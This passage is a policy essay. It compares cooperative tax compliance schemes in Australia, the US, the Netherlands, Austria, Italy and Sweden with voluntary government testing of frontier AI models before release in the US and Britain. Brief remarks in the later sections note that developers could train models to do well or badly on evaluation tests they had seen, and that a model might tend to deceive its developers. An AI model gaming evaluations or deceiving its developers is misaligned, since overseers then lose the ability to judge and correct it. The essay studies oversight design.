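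The ATO's *Top 100 program* sets out how the rating determines the next review. The following year, officials concentrate on the loan, the controls and anything new, without repeating all their work on the mine. If the company adopts a testing plan and documents the loan, its rating can rise to high. For three years after that, officials make detailed enquiries only about significant new transactions and changes, which they expect the company to disclose in real time. In the fourth year, they update their evidence in all four areas. But if the company and the ATO disagree materially about the loan, the ATO can open a specific review or an audit of it.

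The company can also rely on a high rating. According to the ATO's *Tailored high assurance engagement* (2025), officials will not review that year's return again, except for issues they have already listed for further work. Other exceptions include fraud, retrospective changes in the law, and the company's failure to make "full and true disclosure".

This procedure corrects much of what the auditors criticised. Australian officials examine the largest transactions as well as the internal controls, which fits the Dutch finding that good controls are associated with fewer errors but not with a smaller total amount of error. The test of cooperative behaviour is more doubtful, because it depends on officials' own judgement.

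### The latest ratings

| Rating | What the ATO concludes | Next review for a top 100 company | Top 100, June 2025 | Next 1,000, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | The company paid the right amount of income tax | Three lighter years, then a refresh | 64% | 30% |
| Medium | Some areas still need evidence or analysis | Annual review aimed at the gaps | 19% | 59% |
| Low | Officials have specific concerns | Annual review, possibly an audit | 13% | 11% |

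*The other 4% of the top 100 had no rating. The last column covers the 819 companies reviewed so far, out of 983.*

The figures for the top 100 come from the ATO's *Top 100 income tax assurance program* (2025), and those for the next 1,000 come from its *Top 1,000 income tax assurance* (2026). By September 2026, 82% of the top 100 had a high or medium rating, almost the same as a year earlier (83%).

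Only 6% of the top 100 had a high rating in 2019. The ATO attributes the rise since then to companies settling disputes, improving their governance and producing better evidence. The first two would be real gains, but better evidence could also mean that companies have learned what paperwork officials want, without paying any more tax. The ATO also awards the ratings it cites as a sign of the programme's success.

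The results for the next 1,000 give some idea of how long a rating stays accurate. The ATO has reviewed 466 of these companies more than once. Between the last two reviews, the share rated high rose from 25% to 35%, but roughly a third of the companies rated high at the first of these reviews fell to medium at the next (8 of the 25 percentage points). New transactions or stricter officials may explain some of these downgrades, but they are still a good reason not to go long without reviewing a highly rated company. Ratings for the top 100 look more stable, with no downgrades in 2025.

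The ATO also intended the reviews to take place in real time, but its *Findings report summary* (2025) admits that its engagement "has often been retrospective". A year later, it had current-year reviews under way with 95% of the top 100. Companies with a high rating make about 75% of the disclosures that the ATO receives before filing. Based on the 2025 ratings, that is about 1.7 times as many disclosures per company as the rest make. The companies that worry officials most are therefore less forthcoming, though the difference is smaller than the 75% suggests.

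### What the tax gap can prove

The tax gap is the difference between the tax the law requires and the tax the authority collects. The ATO's *Latest estimate and trends for large corporate groups income gap* (2026) covers groups with gross income above $250 million. They should have paid about $96.3 billion in income tax for 2023–24, and they reported $90.9 billion voluntarily. This leaves a gross gap of $5.5 billion, or 5.7%. Corrections after the ATO's checks reduce it to a net gap of $3.5 billion, or 3.7%.

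| Income year | Gross gap | Net gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| 2016–17 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 2018–19 | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 2020–21 | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 2022–23 | 6.3% | 3.7% |
| 2023–24 | 5.7% | 3.7% |

The ATO sees a steady improvement in voluntary compliance over the decade and credits it largely to its Tax Avoidance Taskforce. The trend depends heavily on the starting year. The gross gap has fallen by more than a third since 2018–19, but both the gross and net gaps are slightly larger than in 2016–17, soon after justified trust began. While the share of highly rated top 100 companies rose tenfold, the net gap fell from 4.3% to 3.1%, then rose to 3.7%. The gap therefore offers little support for the ratings, though it doesn't show that they are wrong, because it includes many groups outside the top 100.

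Nobody can observe the tax gap, which is the tax that companies should have paid but didn't. According to the ATO's *Macro-level analysis is giving us confidence*, the estimate of the gap relies on expert views and the results of the ATO's own compliance work. If officials and experts both overlook a form of avoidance, the estimate may never include the tax lost to it. A fall in the estimated gap could then mean that companies are complying better or that the ATO is detecting less. The estimate also reflects how effective past checks were, so better practices take several years to appear in it.

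The ATO also revises its figures. It expects to lower the 2023–24 estimate as disputes are resolved, but in its latest update it raised its estimate of the 2022–23 gross gap from 5.9% to 6.3%. That revision is two-thirds as large as the improvement reported for the following year.

Even if the fall in the gap were measured perfectly, it would not show that cooperation caused it, because Australia also introduced new laws against multinational tax avoidance in these years and expanded the taskforce's work. The ATO's *We have confidence in the tax compliance of large corporate groups* (2026) explains that disputes usually arise in grey areas of the law such as transfer pricing, so part of the gap is tax that the ATO believes companies owe but a court might find they do not.

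### The PwC affair

One of those new laws led to Australia's best-known breach of trust between government and tax advisers. Peter-John Collins, head of international tax at the Australian arm of the accounting firm PwC, belonged to a group that advised the Treasury, the ministry responsible for tax law, on planned rules against multinational tax avoidance. He signed confidentiality agreements in 2013, 2016 and 2018 but shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and abroad, according to The Irish Times' *Former PwC partner banned for two years in Australia for leaking information* (2023). Some of the information reached clients and potential clients. The regulator found that Collins had used it to give PwC an advantage in advising multinationals (King, 2023, *Former PwC partner banned for sharing secret Treasury docs*).

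A timeline from the Parliament of Australia shows how slowly the authorities acted. The law took effect on 1 January 2016, and by April the ATO had noticed companies avoiding it. Collins signed the third agreement with the Treasury in February 2018. The next month the ATO shared information with the federal police, and about a year later the two agencies decided there was too little evidence for a formal investigation. The ATO did not refer Collins to the Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, until July 2020. The public learned of the case in January 2023.

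The PwC affair shows a danger of working closely with industry. Officials need help from people who understand complicated tax structures, and those people can earn large fees by helping clients prepare for new rules before anyone else knows about them. The Treasury relied on a signed promise of confidentiality and had no good way of checking whether Collins kept it. The affair does not count against annual compliance arrangements or justified trust, because the Treasury was writing law, not supervising PwC's taxes, and the confidential information came from the government. It is also not a clear case of capture, since the government went ahead with rules that PwC's clients wanted to avoid.

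An AI regulator would run the same risk if it consulted developers in confidence about a planned reporting threshold, because a developer could design its next training run to stay just below that threshold. Publishing the draft to everyone at once would remove the unfair advantage, but every developer could then plan around the threshold. If officials need confidential advice, they could bar the advisers from related client work until the rules are public.

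The Tax Practitioners Board (2023) cancelled Collins's registration, banned him from reapplying for two years, and sanctioned PwC for failing to manage its conflicts of interest. In May 2023 the Board gave the Senate internal emails that revealed how far the information had spread, and the Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation, according to SmartCompany. The financial regulator ASIC (2023) banned Collins from providing financial services for eight years. The government also warned that it might exclude consultants from high-level discussions of tax policy, as the trade press reported in *PwC leak leads to grumpy government warning to tax advisors*.

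In 2024, the Treasury Laws Amendment (Tax Accountability and Fairness) Act raised the maximum penalty for firms that promote tax exploitation schemes from about $7.8 million to more than $780 million, and extended the board's time limit for investigations from six months to two years. It also let the ATO and the board tell the Treasury about suspected breaches of confidence, which tax secrecy had made difficult. These changes make a breach easier to investigate and increase the maximum penalty for a firm that sells schemes based on it, but they don't help officials detect a breach.

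The sanctions eventually reached PwC's leadership. The Tax Practitioners Board (2025) cancelled the registration of Tom Seymour, who had supervised Collins and later became the firm's chief executive, and banned him for four years. The board closed the last of its nine further cases by October 2025 and ordered PwC to report to it every six months, according to *De Cure and the TPB wrap up work on the PwC tax leaks saga* (Ravlic, 2025).

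## Who joins the tax schemes and what that does to the evidence

Most cooperative compliance schemes let companies decide whether to apply, and the tax authority then admits the applicants it considers trustworthy. Members therefore differ from other companies even before they join. This selection effect is the main reason it is hard to learn much from the good records of American and Dutch members.

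### How a useless scheme can look good

Suppose a country has 1,000 large companies. Of these, 30% are careful and make errors in 20% of their tax returns, while the rest make errors in 60%. The tax authority starts a scheme that changes nobody's behaviour, and only the careful companies join. Auditors then check every return. Members have a third of the others' error rate, which would make the scheme look effective in an annual report. But 480 of the 1,000 returns contain errors, the same number as before the scheme.

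Members can have a lower error rate even when the sorting is less neat than this. If half of the careful companies and a tenth of the others join, the error rate is about 33% among members and 52% among non-members.

Selection can also make a useful scheme look harmful. If all the careless companies joined and the scheme cut their error rate from 60% to 40%, their rate would still be twice the 20% rate of the careful companies outside.

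National audit statistics can mislead too. If the careful companies join and officials stop auditing them, the share of audits that find an error rises from 48% to 60%, although no company behaves worse. Schipp compared 57 countries in *Too Complex to Cooperate?* (2024) and found that audits led to corrections more often in countries with cooperative schemes. Schipp suggests this may be because members drop out of the audit figures.

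Comparing members' returns before and after they join solves part of the problem. In the original example, this comparison would correctly show no change. But it fails when a company joins because it has already changed, for instance by hiring a more cautious tax director, since its returns would have improved without the scheme.

### Why a company would join

*When are enhanced relationship tax compliance programs mutually beneficial?* (De Simone, Sansing and Seidman, 2013) models how a company and a tax authority behave inside and outside a scheme. The two sides remain adversaries in the model, so it doesn't require goodwill. Outside the scheme, a company may claim tax benefits with weak legal support, and officials may waste effort challenging sound claims. Both happen less often inside the scheme, so the two sides together spend less on audits and compliance.

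Whether both sides gain depends on the scheme's cost. Eberhartinger and Zieser (2021), in *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms’ Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management*, note that the model requires a low overall cost, and that reviewing a company's tax positions inside the scheme must cost no more than auditing them later. CAP may not have met these conditions, since TIGTA found that it took substantially more staff hours than traditional audits.

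An invented example, much simpler than the model, shows why a company might refuse to join. Suppose a traditional audit costs the company and the tax authority €300,000 each, and review inside the scheme costs them €100,000 each. Joining saves the company €200,000, but it has to give up a weak claim that would cut its tax by €1 million. If officials would otherwise catch that claim half of the time, it is worth €500,000 to the company on average (ignoring penalties), so the company stays out, even though joining would save the two sides €400,000 in costs between them. An earlier draft of the paper, De Simone, Sansing and Seidman (2012), identifies cases like this, in which one party will not join a scheme that would benefit society.

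If officials would have caught the claim nine times out of ten, its expected value was only €100,000, so the company gains by joining. Similarly, in the model, both sides find a scheme more attractive when the authority gets better at identifying uncertain tax positions. An authority that lets its audit capacity decline because it has a cooperative scheme may therefore lose volunteers as well.

### Which American companies volunteered

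The example also suggests that companies with many weak claims will stay out. In *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits*, Beck and Lisowsky (2014) studied who joined CAP, using the reserves that American companies report in their financial statements for tax benefits they might lose. Companies with moderate reserves were more likely to join than those with small or large ones. According to Dunbar and Duxbury's *The Effect of CAP on Tax Aggressiveness*, this is because a company without reserves has little uncertainty to remove, while a very aggressive one would have to disclose its weak positions.

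The companies outside CAP included both the most cautious and the most aggressive, so a simple comparison of members and non-members could be biased in either direction.

After statistically correcting for selection, Beck and Lisowsky found that members reduced their reserves by about 16.5% relative to non-members, mainly among companies with moderate reserves. This is better evidence than a plain comparison, though the correction works only if the researchers modelled the decision to join correctly. The drop in reserves is also better evidence of certainty than of compliance, because a reserve can disappear whichever way the IRS rules on a doubtful deduction. If the IRS accepts the deduction, the company can release the reserve without paying more tax. If the IRS rejects it, the reserve disappears when the company pays.

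Dunbar and Duxbury asked whether the IRS had picked "tax angels", companies that were never aggressive. Until 2012, companies could join CAP only by invitation. The IRS supplied a list of companies outside CAP, matched to those in the program on income, assets and the ratio of debt to equity. In 2007, when fewer than half of the CAP group had joined, reserves were 1.1% of assets in the CAP group and 1.2% in the other group. By 2011, nearly all of the CAP group had joined and its reserves had fallen to 0.6%, while the other group's were 1.1%.

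This counts somewhat against the idea that members were already cautious about tax before they joined. But Dunbar and Duxbury point out that CAP also settles tax questions sooner, which would reduce reserves even if companies were just as aggressive as before. On their other measures, CAP members paid a higher tax rate on foreign income and a lower federal rate on American income, but after controlling for company characteristics, the only clear difference was the higher foreign rate.

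*Cooperative compliance programmes* (Goslinga, de Jonge and colleagues, 2021) used surveys from 2014 to 2018 to compare large organisations in the Netherlands inside and outside horizontal monitoring. The two groups differed little in their organisational characteristics, except that larger organisations were more likely to join. This is only mildly reassuring, because differences in companies' attitudes to tax would distort a comparison most.

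Who joins also affects how an authority uses its resources. In *Some Realism About Responsive Tax Administration*, Osofsky (2012) argues that CAP may make sense for companies the IRS would audit anyway. If companies that would otherwise escape an audit can also volunteer, the scheme may draw staff away from random audits, which encourage compliance even among companies that aren't audited. Osofsky also describes a "test-drive effect", in which a company can see how officials react to a doubtful position before it files its return and risks penalties for failing to disclose.

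### The Austrian pilot

Austria started a pilot in 2011 with 15 corporate groups, two of which left early. Companies needed a turnover above €40 million, a record of tax compliance, and a tax control framework or the willingness to develop one. Officials also considered their own workload, and excluded financial institutions and the largest industrial groups as too complex. Members had a final audit of past years and then usually met officials two to four times a year. The officials' answers were not legally binding, but the official evaluation suggests that both sides kept to them.

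In 2017 and 2018, Eberhartinger and Zieser asked the person in charge of the scheme at each of the 13 remaining members to complete a questionnaire, and nine did. For comparison, they also asked the heads of tax at 92 large companies in the tax policy group of the Federation of Austrian Industries, and 31 responded. These companies had traditional audits, which cover nearly every year of a large Austrian company's business.

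| What respondents reported | Members (9) | Comparison companies (31) | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax risk now (1 to 7) | 2.00 | 3.19 | Yes |
| Quality of tax risk management now (1 to 7) | 5.48 | 4.25 | Yes |
| Change in tax certainty (−3 to +3) | +2.22 | −0.39 | Yes |
| Change in tax risk (−3 to +3) | −0.78 | +1.19 | Yes |
| Change in quality of risk management (−3 to +3) | +1.22 | +1.13 | No |
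| Change in compliance costs (−3 to +3) | +0.22 | +1.29 | Only before controlling for the period covered |

*Average answers in the survey by Eberhartinger and Zieser. Tax risk means the chance and size of unexpected tax outcomes that could harm the company.*

Members of the Austrian pilot reported a large gain in certainty, and companies that gained more certainty also tended to report a fall in tax risk, or at least a smaller rise. The pilot therefore seems to have given companies what they most wanted from it, as other countries' schemes did.

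The result for compliance costs is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Members' costs rose on average, though less than other companies' costs. The two groups were also describing different periods. Most of the comparison companies covered the past ten years, while members covered the time since they joined, which averaged less than six years. When Eberhartinger and Zieser control for this, the gap shrinks from 1.07 points to 0.78 and is no longer statistically significant. Companies with larger gains in certainty still reported smaller cost increases, but a one-off survey cannot show that the certainty caused the difference.

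The answers on risk management seem to reflect a selection effect. Members rated their systems more than a point higher than the comparison companies did, but both groups reported almost the same improvement. The members most likely already had better systems when they joined, as one would expect from the entry rules. Without the comparison group, readers could easily have credited the pilot with the members' improvement.

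Both groups also reported very similar increases in their own tax compliance, although improving compliance was one of the pilot's stated aims. Members' effective tax rates showed no trend over their years in the scheme. These results don't rule out an effect on compliance, but the study found no evidence of one.

All of this rests on the opinions of nine managers at member companies, who each ran the scheme at their company and had some reason to think well of it. Eberhartinger and Zieser checked that no single respondent drove the main results. This check makes the large difference in certainty fairly convincing as a description of how these managers felt, but it cannot correct for any bias they shared.

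### Incentives in Italy and Sweden

Austria needed only a handful of willing groups for its pilot. A larger scheme needs incentives to attract companies that are not already enthusiastic. Italy wrote its incentives into law, including reduced penalties for members. Schipp gives the Italian size threshold as €10 billion in sales, which excludes almost all companies, but Italy has been lowering it. Holmes, in *Forcing Cooperation*, proposed similar incentives for American taxpayers, including more lenient standards of liability and lower compliance costs.

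Such rewards may also change who joins. A discount on penalties is worth more to a company that expects disputes than to one that rarely makes errors. Legal benefits could therefore bring in some of the companies that a purely voluntary scheme misses. They could also attract companies that want the discount but intend to disclose as little as possible, so officials would need to check new members more carefully.

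Large Swedish companies mostly stayed away from their country's scheme, called "in-depth dialogue". According to Schipp, they already had a trusting relationship with the tax authority and thought the scheme unnecessary, and its introduction made them suspicious. *Taxing Large Businesses* (Björklund Larsen and Oats, 2019), based on interviews with companies, advisers and officials in six European countries, reports that Swedish companies objected openly and then stayed out, which stalled the scheme. The legal obstacles across the six countries included both the difficulty of getting binding answers and the public's access to documents, which is a serious concern for a company about to reveal its doubtful tax positions.

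The OECD says companies' interest in cooperative compliance has been lukewarm because it requires existing trust. But interest was also lukewarm in Sweden, where trust in tax officials was high. In terms of De Simone and colleagues' model, Swedish companies that already got on well with officials may have had little to gain from the scheme, and would have had to disclose more.

Schipp tried to avoid self-selection by comparing companies large enough to qualify for a scheme, whether or not they joined, with smaller ones. In Austria, the qualifying companies' effective tax rates were 3.4 percentage points higher between 2016 and 2020, or 5.9 points when measured by tax paid in cash. In Italy there was no significant difference, which Schipp attributes to the complexity of Italian tax law.

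The Austrian result is too good to be plausibly caused by the scheme, because Schipp counts 219 of the 261 Austrian companies as eligible but the pilot had only 13 member groups. Schipp argues that a scheme's existence alone makes the authority seem more trustworthy to every eligible company. But large and small companies may well pay different tax rates for other reasons, and the study has no data from before the pilot. In Italy, only 29 of 1,477 companies qualified, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect.

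Schipp's comparison between countries has similar weaknesses. Countries with a scheme have less tax evasion according to survey data, but this link is no longer statistically significant when the analysis controls for variables such as income per person and political risk. The data also count Sweden as having an active scheme in every year from 2016 to 2020, although Schipp describes the Swedish scheme as a failure.

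### Equal treatment and state aid

Björklund Larsen and Oats report that some of the Swedish resistance came from the public rather than from companies protecting their own interests. People disliked the idea of a "VIP lane" for certain customers of a public authority. The principle of equal treatment requires officials to treat companies in the same position alike. If only members get quick answers, fewer audits and smaller penalties, companies outside the scheme can argue that the state is favouring their competitors.

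European Union law strengthens this argument. Its state aid rules generally forbid governments from using public resources to give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and affects trade between member states. Tax concessions can count as aid, as cash grants can. A critic could therefore challenge reduced penalties, or early certainty about tax treatment that competitors cannot get, as unlawful state aid.

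The title of a 2019 paper by Majdanska and Pemberton, *Different treatment, same outcome*, sums up the reply. Members owe the same tax as everyone else, and the scheme only changes how and when officials check it. Authorities already audit risky companies more than safe ones, and a company that discloses its doubtful tax positions is in a different situation from one that keeps quiet about them.

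This is convincing for lighter audits and faster answers, provided that any company meeting published criteria can join. It is less convincing for reduced penalties, because members then pay less than non-members for the same error. Early disclosure may justify a discount, but a government could offer that discount to any company that discloses early, whether or not it is in the scheme. A size threshold is also awkward, since a smaller company may be just as willing to disclose. The best defence of a threshold is that officials can work closely with only a limited number of companies.

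The reply also depends on officials applying the law to members as they would to others. An authority should be able to prove from its records that they do, but GAO found that the IRS could not readily do so for CAP.

Britain avoids much of the legal problem by including all its large businesses. Björklund Larsen and Oats found that many people there still suspect the tax authority of favouring large businesses over everyone else. In Denmark, tax officials may give companies guidance but not consultancy, a rule meant to prevent favours. In the Netherlands, outsiders suspect illegitimate favours, which has led to speculation that the country could not introduce horizontal monitoring today.

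### A study that could isolate the effect

Björklund Larsen and Oats could not say whether cooperative compliance had made tax administration more efficient in any of the six countries, because nobody knew what would have happened without it. Choosing participants by lottery would provide a comparison. Tax researchers already use random selection. Most earlier evaluations of how taxpayers respond to audits relied on random audit programmes, according to Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025).

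An authority could choose at random which companies to invite. Suppose it invites half of the companies in the earlier example and again only the careful ones accept, but this time the scheme halves their error rate, from 20% to 10%. The error rate among all the invited companies, including those that declined, is 45%, compared with 48% among the rest. Dividing this 3-point difference by the 30% of invited companies that joined gives 10 points, which is the scheme's true effect on members. Simply comparing the invited companies that joined with those that declined would give a gap of 50 points.

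This calculation assumes that an invitation has no effect on companies that decline it, and that uninvited companies cannot join. It is hard to use in practice because the difference between the invited and uninvited groups is small. By a standard sample-size calculation, a study would need about 4,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and many countries don't have that many large companies.

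Staggered entry is more practical. The authority invites applications, approves the companies that qualify, and draws lots to decide which start now and which wait two years. All the companies in both groups wanted to join, so the study compares an error rate of 10% directly with one of 20%, and about 200 companies in each group would be enough. Chance decides only between equally qualified applicants, and all of them eventually get in, so the delay is easier to defend against the equal treatment objection. The result would apply only to the kind of company that volunteers. Companies on the waiting list might also improve their controls in preparation, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is.

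Even 400 applicants is far more than Austria's pilot or CAP ever had, so small schemes would have to pool their results across countries or follow companies for many years. Frontier AI developers are too few for a lottery among them to measure a moderate effect.

Researchers could use Italy's falling threshold instead of a lottery. They could compare companies that have just become eligible with slightly smaller ones that have not, before and after the change. They would have to include every newly eligible company, whether or not it joined, and make sure that no other tax rule changed at the same size threshold.

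Whatever the design, auditors must check both groups with equal thoroughness, preferably without knowing which companies are members. The Dutch authority has already run audits purely for research. Auditors should examine the largest tax decisions in full as well as count errors, and they should start before the lottery so that the study has a baseline. The authority should also record all the staff time it spends on each group, including hours spent before filing. Companies would have to agree to these audits when they apply.

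## Voluntary testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain

Several frontier developers already voluntarily let American and British officials test their models before release, much as companies choose to join CAP or sign a Dutch covenant. But these arrangements resemble the OECD's "enhanced relationship" of 2008 more than its later versions, because officials depend largely on what each developer decides to show them.

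### The testing agreements since 2024

A small centre in the US Commerce Department does most of the American testing. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

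The centre announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported.

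Officials can test a model before its release and keep studying it afterwards. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which announced the new agreements, the centre's parent institute, NIST, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give testers a version with weakened safeguards, or none, which customers never see. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still contain the knowledge needed to carry one out, and testers who see only the refusal can't tell how dangerous the model would be if someone got round its safeguards.

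The figure of 40 is weaker evidence that officials see models early than it seems. It appears to include tests done after release, and NIST does not say how many models each developer submitted or what changed as a result. Like the IRS's count of closed CAP cases, it measures activity. An unreleased model may also be finished and already in use inside the company. The announcement mentions no duty to hand over checkpoints or to tell officials that a training run has begun, so what officials learn about a model in training depends on what the developer chooses to share.

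In return, developers get a single point of contact in the government and test results they can use to improve their products. Some of the testing can be done in classified settings, which helps companies without access to secret information about weapons or cyber operations. But developers get nothing like the certainty that a tax authority offers, because a good result does not commit the government to anything.

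Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. Leading developers let it test their models before release, again voluntarily, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Its testers look for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as the British institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. As in the United States, pre-release testing comes late in a model's development, and a developer could finish its main training without the institute knowing.

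In December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. He argued that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. This is a serious concern for a country whose institute mostly tests American models. It also gives developers the kind of leverage that Goldman Sachs had over HMRC, because a government that fears losing access will be reluctant to ask more of them.

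### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order to create a second American arrangement. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework, which works roughly as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's cyber abilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
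2. A developer can ask whether a model "under development" is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

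The 30-day period in the order ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be before the public release that press reports often give as the end. It is also a maximum, so a developer that gives officials two days stays within it. An earlier draft suggested 90 days, but the White House postponed the signing after industry complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

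Thirty days may be enough to run prepared tests, but that leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result and comes too late to influence the main training. The period is also tied to release, so the order would not require a developer to tell anyone about a model it used only internally.

The second step is the only one that applies during training. A developer that wants an answer about an unfinished model has to show officials some evidence, perhaps test results from a checkpoint or its own forecast of the model's future capabilities, but the order doesn't specify what kind. Further training could also make an early answer out of date. A checkpoint below the threshold in March could become a covered model in June, so officials would need to test it again.

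The framework is narrower than the centre's agreements because the order defines a covered model by its cyber abilities alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to deceive its developers, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for developing or releasing a model. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. The American CAP memorandum has a similar disclaimer, but a CAP company can still challenge its tax bill. A developer whose model the NSA wrongly classified could not appeal under the order.

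### A secret rulebook

On 3 August 2026 a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. The next day staff went over it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Google as a participant.

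Only those companies know the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The public therefore knows the outline in the order but not the threshold, the confidentiality rules, the criteria for trusted partners, or what happens when officials find something alarming. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

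American officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, because the tests may reveal what they know about weaknesses in computer systems, and because developers could train a model to do well or badly on tests they had seen. But officials could publish the steps and deadlines of the procedure, and the number of models they have assessed, without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

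The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises having the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outsider with the necessary expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because the centres already hold security clearances and take no money from developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The checks would take up part of an already short period, but they would make unequal treatment easier to detect than it was in CAP.

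### What developers get for joining

The order promises developers protection for their secrets and a say in who gets early access, and officials may share their assessments with them. These rewards are modest, given that developers are letting an intelligence agency examine an unreleased product.

The events of June 2026 suggest a stronger motive. According to Forlini, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. This was the first time the American government had asked a domestic developer to limit a launch in advance. OpenAI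 launched the model on 9 July after working closely with officials.

Officials still describe the arrangement as voluntary. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that developers now need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases.

Participation is voluntary under the order, but a company that could lose weeks of sales to an export control has good reason to show its model early. Tax authorities apply milder pressure of this kind when they audit companies outside a cooperative compliance scheme more heavily. A tax director, however, can read the law and estimate how an audit would end. Developers have no published rule on which test results would lead to export controls, and the order leaves every agency's existing powers intact. A developer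 can therefore join, cooperate fully and still have its model blocked. The framework comes closest to certainty when the NSA tells a developer whether its model is covered.

Developers might value protection from legal liability more. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out using the government as a "liability shield" for AI companies. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* has since reported that a White House task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That would be the nearest American equivalent to Italy's reduced penalties for members of its tax scheme. But Emergent is a software vendor, so the report needs confirmation from a better source. Even if it is accurate, urging agencies to be lenient is weaker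 than promising leniency, and federal agencies can't stop a state or a private person from suing.

The administration is also considering more self-regulation. In September Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how officials would monitor it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers, and that the industry may be allowed to set up its own body for safety and security standards. This body could write better technical standards than officials with little experience of training models, but it would give officials early visibility only if its members also had to share information with the government.

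### The American centre loses its public voice

In June 2026 the centre was ordered to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal. Its internal evaluations continued, so the government could still learn about new models, but outsiders lost their main means of judging the centre's work. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

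The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April the Commerce Department hired a former Anthropic employee as director, but he left within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in August after roughly three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

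The report contains no example of an altered finding, so it does not show regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The more immediate risk is political control. An administration could suppress an unfavourable result for a company it likes, or use a minor one against a company it dislikes. Congress has not written the centre's responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, so the centre's staff would have little legal protection in either case.

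OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A critic could say the company is trying to win its examiner's favour, but it may also want competent testers, much as large taxpayers want tax officials who understand their business. Published test results would help to distinguish between these motives, because outside experts could check whether the centre was easier on some developers than on others.

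### Washington asks to go first

The British institute has more money and a steadier public role, but in September 2026 it lost access to an important model. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) quotes an official who explained the request by saying, "Because they're American companies". Officials wanted to secure American systems before allies received the models.

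Anthropic had already withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, and said it was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, said it still had strong relationships with all frontier developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

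The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the two companies had not commented when Reuters published its report.

The American government had a reasonable case for fixing its own systems first, especially if the model could find weaknesses in them. But the episode shows that a foreign government can delay access, a risk that most tax schemes don't have. HMRC can demand documents from any company that does business in Britain, even if the company's home government objects. The institute had only its good relations with Anthropic, which weren't enough to get it the model once the American government wanted to go first. A British scheme for disclosure during training would face the same problem, and probably a worse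 version of it, because information about an unfinished model is more sensitive.

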